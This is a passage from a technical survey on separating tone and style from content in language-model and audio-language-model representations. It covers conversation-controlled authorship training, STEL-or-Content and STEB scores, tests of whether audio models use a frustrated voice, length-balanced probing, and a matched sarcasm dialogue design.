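| None (original RoBERTa) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| From anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| From the same community | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| From the same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The network with no topic control has the highest score in the table, 0.77, on the test set that matches its training. Its score falls to 0.58 when the test negatives come from the same conversation, so much of its apparent skill at recognising authors came from recognising topics. The conversation-controlled network scores about the same on all three tests.

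The control could have created the opposite shortcut, in which a network treats a shared topic as a sign of a different author. Every negative came from the anchor's conversation, but only 27% of the same-author posts did, because the researchers chose those at random from the author's other posts. A network that relied mainly on this shortcut should do badly when negatives come from anywhere, since same-author posts then share a topic with the anchor more often than negatives do. The network did slightly better on that test (0.71 against 0.69), so it probably didn't rely mainly on the shortcut.

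Controlling for the conversation does not remove all differences in content. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of two posts in one conversation, one mentioning "my husband" and the other "my wife". The posts are probably by different people, and a network can use these words to tell them apart without learning anything about style.

The network also learned aspects of style that have little to do with tone. When the researchers sorted posts into seven clusters by their vectors, the most obvious patterns were typing habits. In one cluster, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. Another consisted mostly of posts with curly apostrophes. These habits are part of an author's style, but they can stay the same whether the author is furious or delighted.

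### The STEL-or-Content test

An authorship score can't show whether style or content has more influence on a vector, because both can help to identify an author. Wegmann and colleagues therefore devised a test that sets one against the other. It adapts STEL, the set of parallel paraphrases from *Does It Capture STEL?*. An invented example shows the format:

| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Given text | "hey my lamp came broken, can u send another" |
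| Same style, different content | "gonna be late tmrw, just start without me" |
| Same content, different style | "My lamp arrived broken. Could you please send another?" |

The network passes if the given text's vector is closer to that of the same-style alternative than to that of the other alternative. This is difficult because the other alternative shares words such as "lamp", "broken" and "another" with the given text.

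Guessing between two alternatives scores 0.5. The network trained on triples without content control scored 0.24, the one controlled only for community scored 0.32, and the one controlled for conversation scored 0.42. Controlling for conversation rather than only for community therefore made a difference here, even though the two controls looked almost equal on authorship.

A score below 0.5 means that shared content usually brings two texts closer together than shared style does, though the vectors may still contain information about style. At 0.42, the same-content alternative was still nearer in 58% of cases, so "content-independent" describes the aim rather than the result. The next table compares this test with the original STEL, in which the network matches two texts to two others by style, without help from content.

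| Style feature | Items | Original STEL, conversation control | STEL-or-Content, no control | STEL-or-Content, conversation control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 815 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Complex or simple | 815 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Digits in place of letters | 100 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Contractions | 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All | 1,830 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The difference is clearest for contractions. The conversation-controlled network matched sentences by contraction use almost perfectly when content did not compete with style, but in 96% of the STEL-or-Content items it chose the sentence with the same content instead. Only formality scored above 0.5 on these items, and it accounted for most of the overall score of 0.42.

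A high STEL-or-Content score would not prove that a network detects style, because the simple rule "choose the text that shares fewer words" would also score very well. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the original STEL and the authorship results. All the networks trained on triples scored 0.71 on the original STEL, compared with 0.80 for RoBERTa before this training. Some of that drop reflects ambiguous test items, but the training may also have removed some information about style.

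The highest achievable score may also be below 1. In each STEL pair, one text is more formal than the other, but how formal each one is isn't controlled. The "different-style" alternative can therefore be closer in formality to the given text than the "same-style" one is.

### Generated parallel examples

Natural conversations control topic only loosely. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) cite a triple where the anchor and another post by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while a different author's post complains that there is no Android version. Content can therefore still help identify which two posts share an author.

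Patel and colleagues replaced such triples with generated ones. They chose 40 style features, including active voice, contractions, emojis, formality, politeness and sarcasm. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one with less or none of it. The prompts varied the sentences by specifying a topic taken from web text, a length, a tense and a point of view.

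A triple for active voice has this form:

| Role | Sentence | Compared with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | An active sentence about adoring a designer leather bag | – |
| Positive | An active sentence about rising temperatures and tropical diseases | Same style, different content |
| Negative | The sentence about the bag in the passive, ending "was adored by me" | Different style, same content |

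In half of the triples, the negative is a rewording of the anchor. In the other half, it is a rewording of the positive, so it differs from the anchor in both style and content. The method produced about 320,000 triples. In a check with ten ratings per item, 92% of graduate students' judgements matched the intended presence or absence of the feature.

The researchers trained one model on generated triples alone and the main StyleDistance model on an equal mix of generated triples and triples from Wegmann and colleagues. The table gives scores averaged over five features, the four above plus emojis.

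| Model | Original STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa before training | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Conversation control | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance, mixed triples | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, generated triples only | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The conversation-controlled model scores 0.22 here, compared with 0.42 earlier, because this average counts every feature equally, while the earlier one gave formality and complexity 89% of the weight. Weighting the four original features by their number of items also shrinks the mixed model's lead from seven points to less than two. The mixed model gained most on contractions, where its score rose from 0.02 to 0.20, while its formality score hardly changed.

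### The generator's habits

Generated pairs give the researcher much closer control over content, but one language model wrote every example of every feature. If GPT-4 tends to signal sarcasm with "Oh, great" or politeness with "I would appreciate it", a network can learn those phrases and appear to have learned the feature. The passive sentence about the bag is also awkward, since few people would write that something "was adored by me", and a network might use that awkwardness to tell the pair apart. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have systematic biases and that some patterns repeat.

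The generated-only model transferred to human-written test sentences, so it can't have learned only GPT-4's quirks. But transfer was weaker for features missing from its training. Its STEL-or-Content score fell from 0.31 to 0.22 without examples of the five tested features, and to 0.18 without related features as well. Its score on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero once the contraction examples were removed. Its formality score fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.73 with the full set to 0.67 and then 0.49.

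The emoji scores suggest a mismatch between generated and natural text. On the original STEL, RoBERTa scored 0.98 for emojis before this training and 0.63 after training on generated data alone. Adding natural triples raised the score to 0.99.

*Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey, describes a more recent style encoder that learns by helping to reconstruct human posts from machine paraphrases, without author labels or a list of features. A separate, fixed encoder supplies the meaning, so the style encoder should supply whatever the paraphrase lost. The style encoder matched texts by style about as well as StyleDistance (84% against 85% on STEL). A paraphrase can lose tone, vocabulary and punctuation all at once, which is a drawback for research on tone.

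### Content independence in 2026

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) is the most comprehensive recent comparison, a benchmark that tests 40 models on 96 datasets. Its content-independence score extends STEL-or-Content to 11 datasets. The model has to order texts by style despite an extra distractor text with the same content but an unrelated style. The chance level depends on the number of texts in a task, so 50 out of 100 is not a suitable baseline.

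The benchmark also includes easy, medium and hard authorship tests. Topic helps in all but the hard test. The table gives AUROC on these tests, multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. CISR is the conversation-controlled model from Wegmann and colleagues, LUAR learns from authorship without that control, and E5 is a model of meaning.

| Model | Authorship, easy | Authorship, medium | Authorship, hard | Content independence |
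|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-v2 | 88.5 | 68.1 | 48.2 | 5.2 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 86.6 | 75.9 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 53.9 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 29.1 |

Of these five models, E5 does best on the easy set but no better than guessing on the hard one. CISR does best when topic can't help. Wang notes that no model in the benchmark does well at both content independence and retrieving an author's other texts. On retrieval, LUAR scores 77.6 and CISR 45.9. The subjects people write about are evidence of who they are, so LUAR's sensitivity to content is a fault only if someone uses it to measure style.

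Rivera Soto and colleagues note that StyleDistance was trained on two of the 11 datasets, and that its 12-point lead over CISR shrinks to about two points without them. Training on generated parallel examples therefore seems to improve only slightly on using same-conversation negatives in general, but much more on data similar to those examples.

A high score on content independence does not necessarily mean that a model captures style well. GPT-2 XL, an older language model with no training in style, scores nearly as high as CISR on content independence but close to guessing on all three authorship tests. Its vectors probably reflect both content and style too weakly for the distractor to affect the result much. These tests compare whole vectors, but a linear probe can give weight to only the useful parts. Probes on GPT-2 XL's vectors were right 49% of the time when predicting which of five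 ranges a linguistic feature fell into, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Setting tone against content

Tone researchers can apply this control by taking angry and calm messages from the same conversations, which would reduce the kind of topic imbalance that Xenos and colleagues found in steering directions. Each conversation should supply equal numbers of angry and calm messages, to avoid the 27% against 100% imbalance in the Reddit triples. Speaker roles should also be balanced across tones. In a customer-service conversation, most angry messages come from the customer and most calm ones from the agent, so a probe could learn to tell customers from agents.

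However, same-conversation negatives don't control for vocabulary. Like matched pairs, they cancel much of the content term $c$ in the additive model but leave the wording term $w$, so insults could still reveal the label.

STEL-or-Content can also be adapted to tone. For example, an angry message about a broken lamp could be compared with an angry message about a late train and a calm message about the lamp. A linear probe gives each message a score, and it passes if the angry lamp message's score is closer to the angry train message's score than to the calm lamp message's. A probe that has learned to associate lamps with anger could do well on held-out messages from the same collection as its training data and still have an accuracy below 0.5 on this test.

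A version that controls for vocabulary would replace the shared topic with shared insults. The given message would be angry and insulting, one alternative would be angry but courteous, and the other would be affectionate but contain the same insults. The "fewer shared words" rule is less of a problem for a probe than for a style representation under training, because a probe scores each message separately, without access to the overlap between them.

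## The same words spoken in another voice

A speaker can say "My order arrived broken" calmly or angrily, and the transcript is the same both times. The two recordings are a true minimal pair because they differ only in prosody, which includes pitch, speed, loudness and emphasis. In the additive model of tone and wording, subtracting one recording's hidden state from the other's cancels both the content term $c$ and the wording term $w$. A word-only baseline can't do better than chance because it receives the same input for both recordings in a pair.

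However, a probe can also use shortcuts in how the words are spoken. If impatient people talk faster, it can separate the recordings by length alone. Speech studies therefore have to control for simple acoustic features, much as text studies control for words.

These tests need a model that accepts audio. An audio-language model uses a network called an audio encoder to turn the recording into vectors, then gives those vectors to a language model. Older voice assistants transcribe the speech first and give the language model only the text, which leaves out how the words were spoken.

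### Crossing frustrated words with a frustrated voice

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) varies wording and voice independently. Its dataset, VoxAffect, contains 353 tasks from four benchmarks that test knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. Each task appears in all four combinations of neutral or frustrated wording and neutral or frustrated voice, which gives 1,412 clips averaging about 43 seconds.

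A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned each task into a script for reading aloud. It then rewrote the script so that the user sounds impatient and seems to doubt that the assistant will answer carefully. The rewrite had to keep every number, option and format instruction, and could not add insults, threats or deadlines. One frustrated version of an algebra problem begins, "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully".

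A speech synthesiser read both scripts twice, once instructed to sound calm and neutral and once to sound strongly frustrated and impatient. The researchers used 55 synthetic voices and kept the same one for all four versions of a task. They confirmed the match with a speaker-recognition model, whose vectors for clips of the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.14 for different speakers.

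The wording was harder to control than the voice. An automatic audit rejected 47 of the original 400 rewrites, often because the impatient version omitted information. One rewrite referred to the options as "A through J as given" without listing them. Three reviewers then checked the remaining 353 and revised five.

### How well people heard the frustration

Luo and colleagues also ran a manipulation check, which tests whether the stimuli carry the intended difference. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks, in both voices but always with neutral wording. They were told to judge only the voice and labelled each excerpt neutral or frustrated.

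The listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts and 25% of the neutral-voice excerpts as frustrated, so 65.3% of their 1,000 judgements were correct. Nine of the ten listeners did significantly better than chance. They also rated how intense the frustration was from 1 to 5. The frustrated version had the higher average rating for 88% of the tasks, and its average rating was 0.73 points higher overall.

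The frustration is therefore audible but mild, despite the instruction to sound strongly frustrated. Automatic tools gave similar results. A tool that scores arousal, or intensity, gave the frustrated voice a higher score in 76% of pairs, but an emotion classifier labeled 82% of the frustrated-voice clips "neutral".

### What eight models reported

The researchers gave eight audio-language models the same instruction as the listeners, to ignore the words and label the voice. They call this a "tone probe", though it prompts the model rather than training a classifier on its hidden states. The table shows the percentage of clips each model labelled frustrated. The last column comes from a separate test with 96 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in a very angry voice.

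| Model | Both neutral | Only the voice frustrated | Only the wording frustrated | Both frustrated | Actors' anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.5 | 0.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.1 | 1.1 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.8 | 1.6 | 60.2 | 66.1 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.6 | 1.7 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 94.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
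| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 72.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 2.5 | 3.1 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 96.9 |

With neutral wording, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated-voice clips frustrated. The wording had a far larger effect, even though the question told the models to ignore it. Luo and colleagues summarise this with two averages. If $p_{wv}$ is the share of clips labelled frustrated, with $w = 1$ for frustrated wording and $v = 1$ for a frustrated voice, the sensitivities to voice and to wording are:

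$$S_v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{01} - p_{00}) + (p_{11} - p_{10})\right]$$

$$S_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{10} - p_{00}) + (p_{11} - p_{01})\right]$$

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the voice adds 0.3 points with neutral wording and 2.5 with frustrated wording, so $S_v$ is 1.4. The wording adds about 70 points in one voice and 72 in the other, so $S_w$ is about 71. Across the eight models, $S_v$ ranges from 0.5 to 3.4 points and $S_w$ from 41 to 75.

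The ten listeners, who also judged excerpts with frustrated wording, showed the reverse pattern. The same calculation gives them a sensitivity of about 28 points to the voice and 10 to the wording. Part of the 10 points may come from the voice itself, because the synthesiser could have read the frustrated lines with a little more feeling. The emotion-recognition tool labelled nine of the neutral-voice clips angry when the wording was frustrated and four when it was neutral.

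The actors' recordings show that seven of the models can report anger in a voice when it is strong enough, so their failure on VoxAffect is specific to milder frustration. Muse Spark 1.3 detected only about a fifth of the actors' anger, so its zeros are less informative.

In another test, two of the models heard both versions of a task and had to choose the more frustrated one. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 50% of the time and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 53%. But Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials and MiMo in 77%, so the test mostly measured a preference for the second position.

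Luo and colleagues argue that a frustrated voice registers as frustration only when the words are frustrated too. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the frustrated voice added 5.9 points with frustrated wording and only 0.8 with neutral wording. These figures are hard to compare, because a model that almost always answers "neutral" has little room to show an effect in percentage points. The frustrated voice raised the odds of a "frustrated" answer by about 29% with frustrated wording and roughly doubled them with neutral wording. That doubling is only from about three clips to six, so it may be chance. Still, the data don't rule out a small effect of the voice in both cases, hidden by a strong preference for "neutral".

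The models also attempted the tasks themselves. A frustrated voice had no clear effect on accuracy for seven of the eight models, and frustrated wording had no clear effect for any. Luo and colleagues point out that the voice result is weak evidence of robustness, since the models didn't report the frustration. The wording result is better evidence because they did report it. It is also closer to the weak effects of rude prefixes than to the losses that Dokme and colleagues found, probably because VoxAffect's rewrites mostly add impatient remarks around a task without making its contents unpleasant.

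MiMo-V2.6-Flash was the exception. Its accuracy rose by 7.7 points when a frustrated voice spoke neutral words, and the gain remained significant after correction for 24 tests. It disappeared when the words also expressed frustration, and nobody has explained this pattern.

### Reading the voice from hidden states

A model may represent a voice as frustrated without reporting the frustration. Luo and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B. They used only the 706 clips with neutral wording, so the two clips in each pair had the same words and speaker.

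The probes used hidden states from three places: the audio encoder, averaged over time; the language model, averaged over the audio tokens; and the language model's last token before its answer. The researchers trained and tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation and kept both clips of a task in the same fold.

Clip length needed a separate correction. The frustrated clip was shorter in 234 of the 353 pairs, so the rule "the shorter clip is the frustrated one" would be right 66% of the time. The researchers therefore divided the pairs into those with a shorter frustrated clip, $X_<$, and those with a longer one, $X_>$, and gave both groups equal weight:

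$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g \in \{<,\,>\}} \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_g}\,\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{frustrated}}(x) > f_{\text{neutral}}(x)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the probe's score for a clip, and the bracket is 1 if the frustrated clip of task $x$ scores higher and 0 otherwise. The length rule is now right for every pair in the first group and wrong for every pair in the second, so it scores 0.5. This length-balanced accuracy slightly underestimates a good probe's performance, because people also express impatience by speaking quickly.

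Balancing for length keeps a probe from scoring higher by using clip length, but not by using pitch or loudness. For a second version of each probe, the researchers therefore measured 18 acoustic features of every clip, including pitch, loudness and the rate at which sounds begin. They fitted a linear regression to predict the hidden state from these features and the clip's length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on the remainder. Like conditional probing, this measures what the hidden states add to a simpler baseline. The table gives length-balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

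| Where the probe reads | Qwen2.5-Omni | After removing acoustic features | MiMo-Audio | After removing acoustic features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, middle layer | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Language model over the audio, middle layer | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Language model at the answer, last layer | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

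A probe trained on the 18 acoustic features alone also scored 0.67, so the first row is no evidence that the encoders represent anything about frustration beyond pitch and tempo. Both encoders still score well above 0.5 after those features are removed, which is better evidence. The remaining difference could still be an acoustic property that the 18 features miss, such as a tense or breathy voice.

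Luo and colleagues conclude that the models "hear" the voice but do not "listen" to it, because the signal fades on the way to the answer. This description fits MiMo-Audio less well than the other model. In MiMo-Audio, most of the loss happens before the language model receives any input, when the system compresses the encoder's output into a small set of codes and accuracy drops from 0.69 to 0.55. The language model therefore mostly lacks the signal rather than ignoring it, although the score of 0.59 after removing acoustic features suggests that a little gets through.

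In Qwen2.5-Omni, the raw score is 0.60 in the middle of the language model and 0.61 at the answer, so it does not visibly fade between those two points. The drop from 0.67 in the encoder is uncertain because the 95% intervals (0.62 to 0.73 and 0.56 to 0.67) overlap. Removing the acoustic features lowers the score at the answer to 0.56, with an interval that extends down to 0.50, so the signal that reaches the answer may be little more than pitch and speed.

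Even the encoder probes did worse than human listeners. The average rating from ten listeners put the frustrated clip higher in 88% of pairs, compared with 67% and 69% for the probes on the encoders' middle layers and 73% for one on a later layer of MiMo-Audio's encoder. Averaging makes the human figure more reliable than a single listener's would be, but the gap suggests that the probes miss some of what people can hear. One reason may be that the probes average over the whole clip, and many clips last more than a minute and consist largely of answer options read aloud.

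These results cover only one mild emotion in English speech from one synthesiser, in requests with no earlier conversation. Frustrated people may sound quite different.

### Acted emotions, and questions without a question mark

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used human recordings and stronger contrasts. They studied four audio-language models, including Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with three collections in which speakers repeat the same sentences:

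| Collection | Contrast | Clips | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IViE | Question or statement | 430 | 72 |
| CREMA-D | Happy, sad, angry or neutral | 4,348 | 91 |
| VESUS | Happy, sad, angry or neutral | 10,073 | 10 |

In IViE, for example, speakers read "He is on the lilo" both as a statement and as a question, and only the rise or fall of the voice distinguishes the two.

Peng and Nuchged first trained linear probes on the audio vectors passed to the language model, and always tested them on new speakers. For three of the models, the probes identified the four emotions with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.92. The right baseline is the accuracy of probes on untrained copies of the networks, which was typically between 0.38 and 0.60. This is higher than the 0.25 expected from guessing because a random network still passes on much of the loudness and pitch. The fourth model, Phi-4-multimodal, scored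 0.42 on VESUS, no better than its untrained copy, so it seems to lose the emotion before the language model receives it, as MiMo-Audio does.

They then compared the language model's internal representations with its answers. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state, as if the model had to answer at that layer. This produces a score for "angry" against the other emotions, or for "question" against "statement", and AUROC measures how well the score ranks the clips.

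To measure the effect of the voice on the answer, the researchers asked each model the same question under three conditions: with the recording, with only the transcript, and with a transcript that names the delivery, such as "(with anger)". If $R$ is the average share of each class that the model identifies correctly, the voice's contribution is:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{recording}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{named}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

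On another collection, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 with the transcript, 0.371 with the recording and 0.970 with the emotion named. The gain from the recording was 0.212, or 26% of the 0.811 gain from naming the emotion.

In IViE, the written questions end with a question mark and the statements with a full stop, so a model could have identified the label from the punctuation. For the transcript condition, Peng and Nuchged replaced these transcripts with unpunctuated sentences. The emotional sentences needed no such change because each one ends the same way in every emotion.

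| Model | Internal AUROC, VESUS | Recovery, VESUS | Recovery, CREMA-D | Recovery, IViE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.63 | 24% | 48% | 36% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.56 | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.84 | 43% | 92% | 30% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.81 | 59% | Excluded | 0% |

The excluded result is for a collection that DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on. Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the eleven remaining combinations as "underuse", meaning that the model represents the delivery but expresses it only partly. The clearest case is DeSTA2.5-Audio on IViE. A linear probe perfectly separated the model's hidden states for questions from those for statements, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

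Removing punctuation from the IViE sentences left a word cue in place. One of the three sentence pairs is "We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?", so the pronoun alone identifies the label. A probe that recognised the sound of "we" and "you", and guessed on the other two pairs, would be right about 67% of the time. The audio probes scored between 71% and 81% on IViE, so intonation may explain less of their accuracy than a comparison with 50% suggests. The emotion collections don't have this problem.

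"Underuse" also includes cases where a model's decision threshold is poorly set. AUROC depends only on how the clips rank, so a model can rank every angry clip above every neutral one and still call them all neutral if its threshold for answering "angry" is too high. DeSTA2.5-Audio's answers to the IViE questions look like an extreme case. A preference for a default answer could also explain why the models in VoxAffect rarely chose "frustrated".

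To test whether the signal affects the answer, Peng and Nuchged took the difference between the average hidden states of two classes and added it at the layer where the logit lens worked best. This shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 two-way comparisons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D clips that the model called angry rose from 37% to 100%. But at high strengths, the change also made models call some neutral clips angry, and Peng and Nuchged accept that it pushes answers towards one class without restoring correct judgement. The layers they changed are also late in the model, such as layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where a change can affect the choice of the next word almost directly.

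Two other studies from 2026 appear to agree. As Luo and colleagues summarise them, *Heard but not heeded* finds that speaking style can be decoded from audio encoders but that models don't use it in their output, and *CLASH*, a study of spoken sarcasm, finds that changes to the sound shift a model's scores without changing its decisions. The sarcasm result would make sense if the voice moves the score without pushing it across a decision threshold.

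### When the recordings change as well as the cue

In an earlier benchmark study, *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached the blunter conclusion that audio-language models "transcribe" more than they "listen". Their benchmark has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, assembled from existing collections and divided into four conditions. The table gives the range of accuracy for five audio-language models and the score from always choosing the most common emotion.

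| Condition | Recording only | Recording and transcript | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.5–34.9% | 15.2–41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 30.7–42.4% | 36.0–43.1% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 35.8–38.5% | 36.0–42.6% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words | 15.7–22.7% | – | 32.6% |

Given only the recordings, no model did better in the last two conditions than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The condition with conflicting cues uses sarcastic scenes from television programmes, and the models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models detect the conflict but can't tell which emotion is being expressed. The same pattern would appear if the models tended to give those two answers for any theatrical speech.

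To allow for such habits, they also calculate the accuracy a model would reach if its answers had nothing to do with the questions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. The expected accuracy is particularly useful when the models receive only the neutral transcripts, where "neutral" is always the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% by answering "neutral" 96.6% of the time, so its expected accuracy is also 96.6%, and we can't tell from the score whether it understood any particular sentence.

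The most direct evidence that words can override the voice comes from giving models a transcript along with the recording. The transcript only repeats words already in the recording, yet for neutral sentences spoken in an emotional voice, adding it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 34.9% to 41.7%.

The neutral sentences come from actors in recording studios, the matching ones partly from podcasts and online videos, and the conflicting ones from sitcoms, so the four conditions are not a crossed design. A difference in accuracy between them could therefore be due to the recordings, the speakers or the mix of emotions as well as the relation between words and voice. VoxAffect avoids this problem by using the same tasks and speakers in all four cells. The eight models it tested, most of them newer, still relied far more on wording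 than on voice.

### Fixed lines with fitting replies

Listeners show that they have understood a speaker's tone by replying appropriately. Nakaguro and Yoshino (2026), in *Exploring Emotional Nuances in Spoken Dialogue*, built a dataset around this idea. They took 149 short Japanese lines from a library of copyright-free literature and had six trained speakers record each one as happy, relaxed, angry, sad and neutral, which makes 4,470 recordings. An annotator wrote a reply to suit each emotion, starting from ChatGPT's suggestions. The reply to an angry "Can you do it?" is "I'm sorry. I'll do it now," while in reply to a sad one, the other person offers to do it instead and tells the speaker to cheer up.

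The researchers then shuffled the replies among the five versions of each line to create mismatches. A mismatched reply still fits the words, so a classifier has to use the voice to reject it. The matched and mismatched sets also contain much the same replies, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which replies are common in each set.

On a balanced set of matches and mismatches, the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Nakaguro and Yoshino then trained a detector that combines a vector $x$ for the line and its reply with a signal $c$ for the emotion:

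$$\text{FiLM}(x, c) = \gamma(c) \odot x + \beta(c)$$

The emotion signal determines a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each number in the text vector, so the same words can lead to a different judgement for each emotion. The form of the signal made a great difference:

| Emotion signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True emotion label | 93.8% |
| Label predicted from the sound | 91.2% |
| Vector from an emotion classifier | 72.0% |
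| Acoustic features | 50.4% |

Another classifier predicted the emotion from the acoustic features with 88.3% accuracy, so the features contain information about the emotion, but the detector couldn't use them directly. Information can therefore be present in a system's input without affecting its decisions, even when the system is a small network trained for this exact task.

The high scores may partly reflect memorization. Each combination of line and emotion occurs in six voices, apparently with the same reply. The paper describes a split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but doesn't mention keeping all recordings of a line in the same part of the split. If they weren't kept together, nearly every combination in the test set also occurs in training, and the detector could have memorized which reply goes with each combination.

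The labels also have faults. For "I have a favor to ask you", the relaxed and neutral replies are identical, so swapping them produces a pair that is labeled a mismatch but actually matches. The first author supervised the recordings, but no independent listeners confirmed that each line conveyed its intended emotion, and pitch and loudness hardly differ between the relaxed and neutral versions. The dataset's best feature is its structure, because a probe trained on these recordings would have to detect the voice, and researchers could use the replies to test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

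### What carries over to text

The exact minimal pair does not carry over to text, because a written message has no second voice. The nearest equivalent is to keep a reply fixed and change what comes before it. For example, "Great, thanks" is warm after a refund and bitter after a third failed delivery. A word-only baseline given just the reply would score at chance, while the model's hidden states for those two words can differ. But the model can also carry information about the earlier events into those hidden states, as Claude may have done in the test with the "really good" and "really hard" marriages, so a probe on the reply could be detecting the failed delivery rather than the sarcasm.

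Relying on wording counts as a mistake in VoxAffect because the question was about the voice and the voice was available. In written messages, wording is the legitimate evidence of tone, so a sensitivity to wording of 41 to 75 points doesn't show that text-only models mistake words for tone. Peng and Nuchged likewise say the failure they study has no text-only counterpart, since it involves sound passing through an encoder. The broader gap between what a probe can find and what a model uses does occur in text, as Palit and colleagues found for toxicity.

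Length-balanced accuracy, by contrast, carries over unchanged. If the angry message is longer in most pairs, a researcher can divide the pairs by which message is longer and give both groups equal weight. This requires a reasonable number of pairs in which the angry message is shorter, so the researcher may need to write some deliberately.

Anyone who builds a text dataset from recorded conversations should check whether the annotators heard the audio. If they did, they will have labeled some messages "frustrated" because of a tone of voice that the transcript doesn't preserve. A text probe can get those labels right only by luck or through a confound such as topic, so the labels should come from people who read only the transcript the model receives.

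## How to build a matched dialogue dataset

The design below builds text dialogues from scratch around a fixed closing remark, whose tone depends on the turns before it. The design is an illustration, not a published dataset, and all its dialogues are invented.

### Four dialogues about one order

A user asks a shop's assistant to cancel or keep an order. The assistant reports that the order was cancelled or kept. In every case, the user ends with "Great, thank you." The ending reads as sincere if the shop did what the user asked, and most readers will probably hear sarcasm if it did the opposite.

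| User asks for the order to be | Assistant reports that it was | Ending | Uses of "cancelled" | Uses of "kept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Cancelled | Sincere | 2 | 0 |
| Kept | Kept | Sincere | 0 | 2 |
| Cancelled | Kept | Sarcastic | 1 | 1 |
| Kept | Cancelled | Sarcastic | 1 | 1 |

The two sincere dialogues together contain "cancelled" twice and "kept" twice, and so do the two sarcastic ones. All the other words are the same throughout. A linear classifier that counts words gives each dialogue the score:

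$$s = a\,n_{\text{cancelled}} + b\,n_{\text{kept}} + c$$

The sincere dialogues score $2a + c$ and $2b + c$. Both sarcastic ones score $a + b + c$, halfway between, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Accuracy is less reliable here because a classifier that labels only the "cancelled, cancelled" dialogue sincere gets three of the four right, even though its scores rank the two classes no better than chance.

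The guarantee also depends on the baseline using raw word counts. A baseline that records only whether each word occurs could separate the classes perfectly, because only the sarcastic dialogues contain both "cancelled" and "kept". Many TF-IDF programs scale each text's vector to the same length, which reintroduces a similar clue.

Having the assistant report either "The order was cancelled, not kept" or "The order was kept, not cancelled" fixes this, because both words then appear in every dialogue. When the user asks for a cancellation, the dialogue contains "cancelled" twice and "kept" once, whether the ending is sincere or sarcastic. The two versions have the same count of every word but opposite labels, so no classifier limited to word counts, linear or not, can exceed 50% accuracy. A probe that does better must be using information about how the words are arranged.

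### An unmet request is not yet sarcasm

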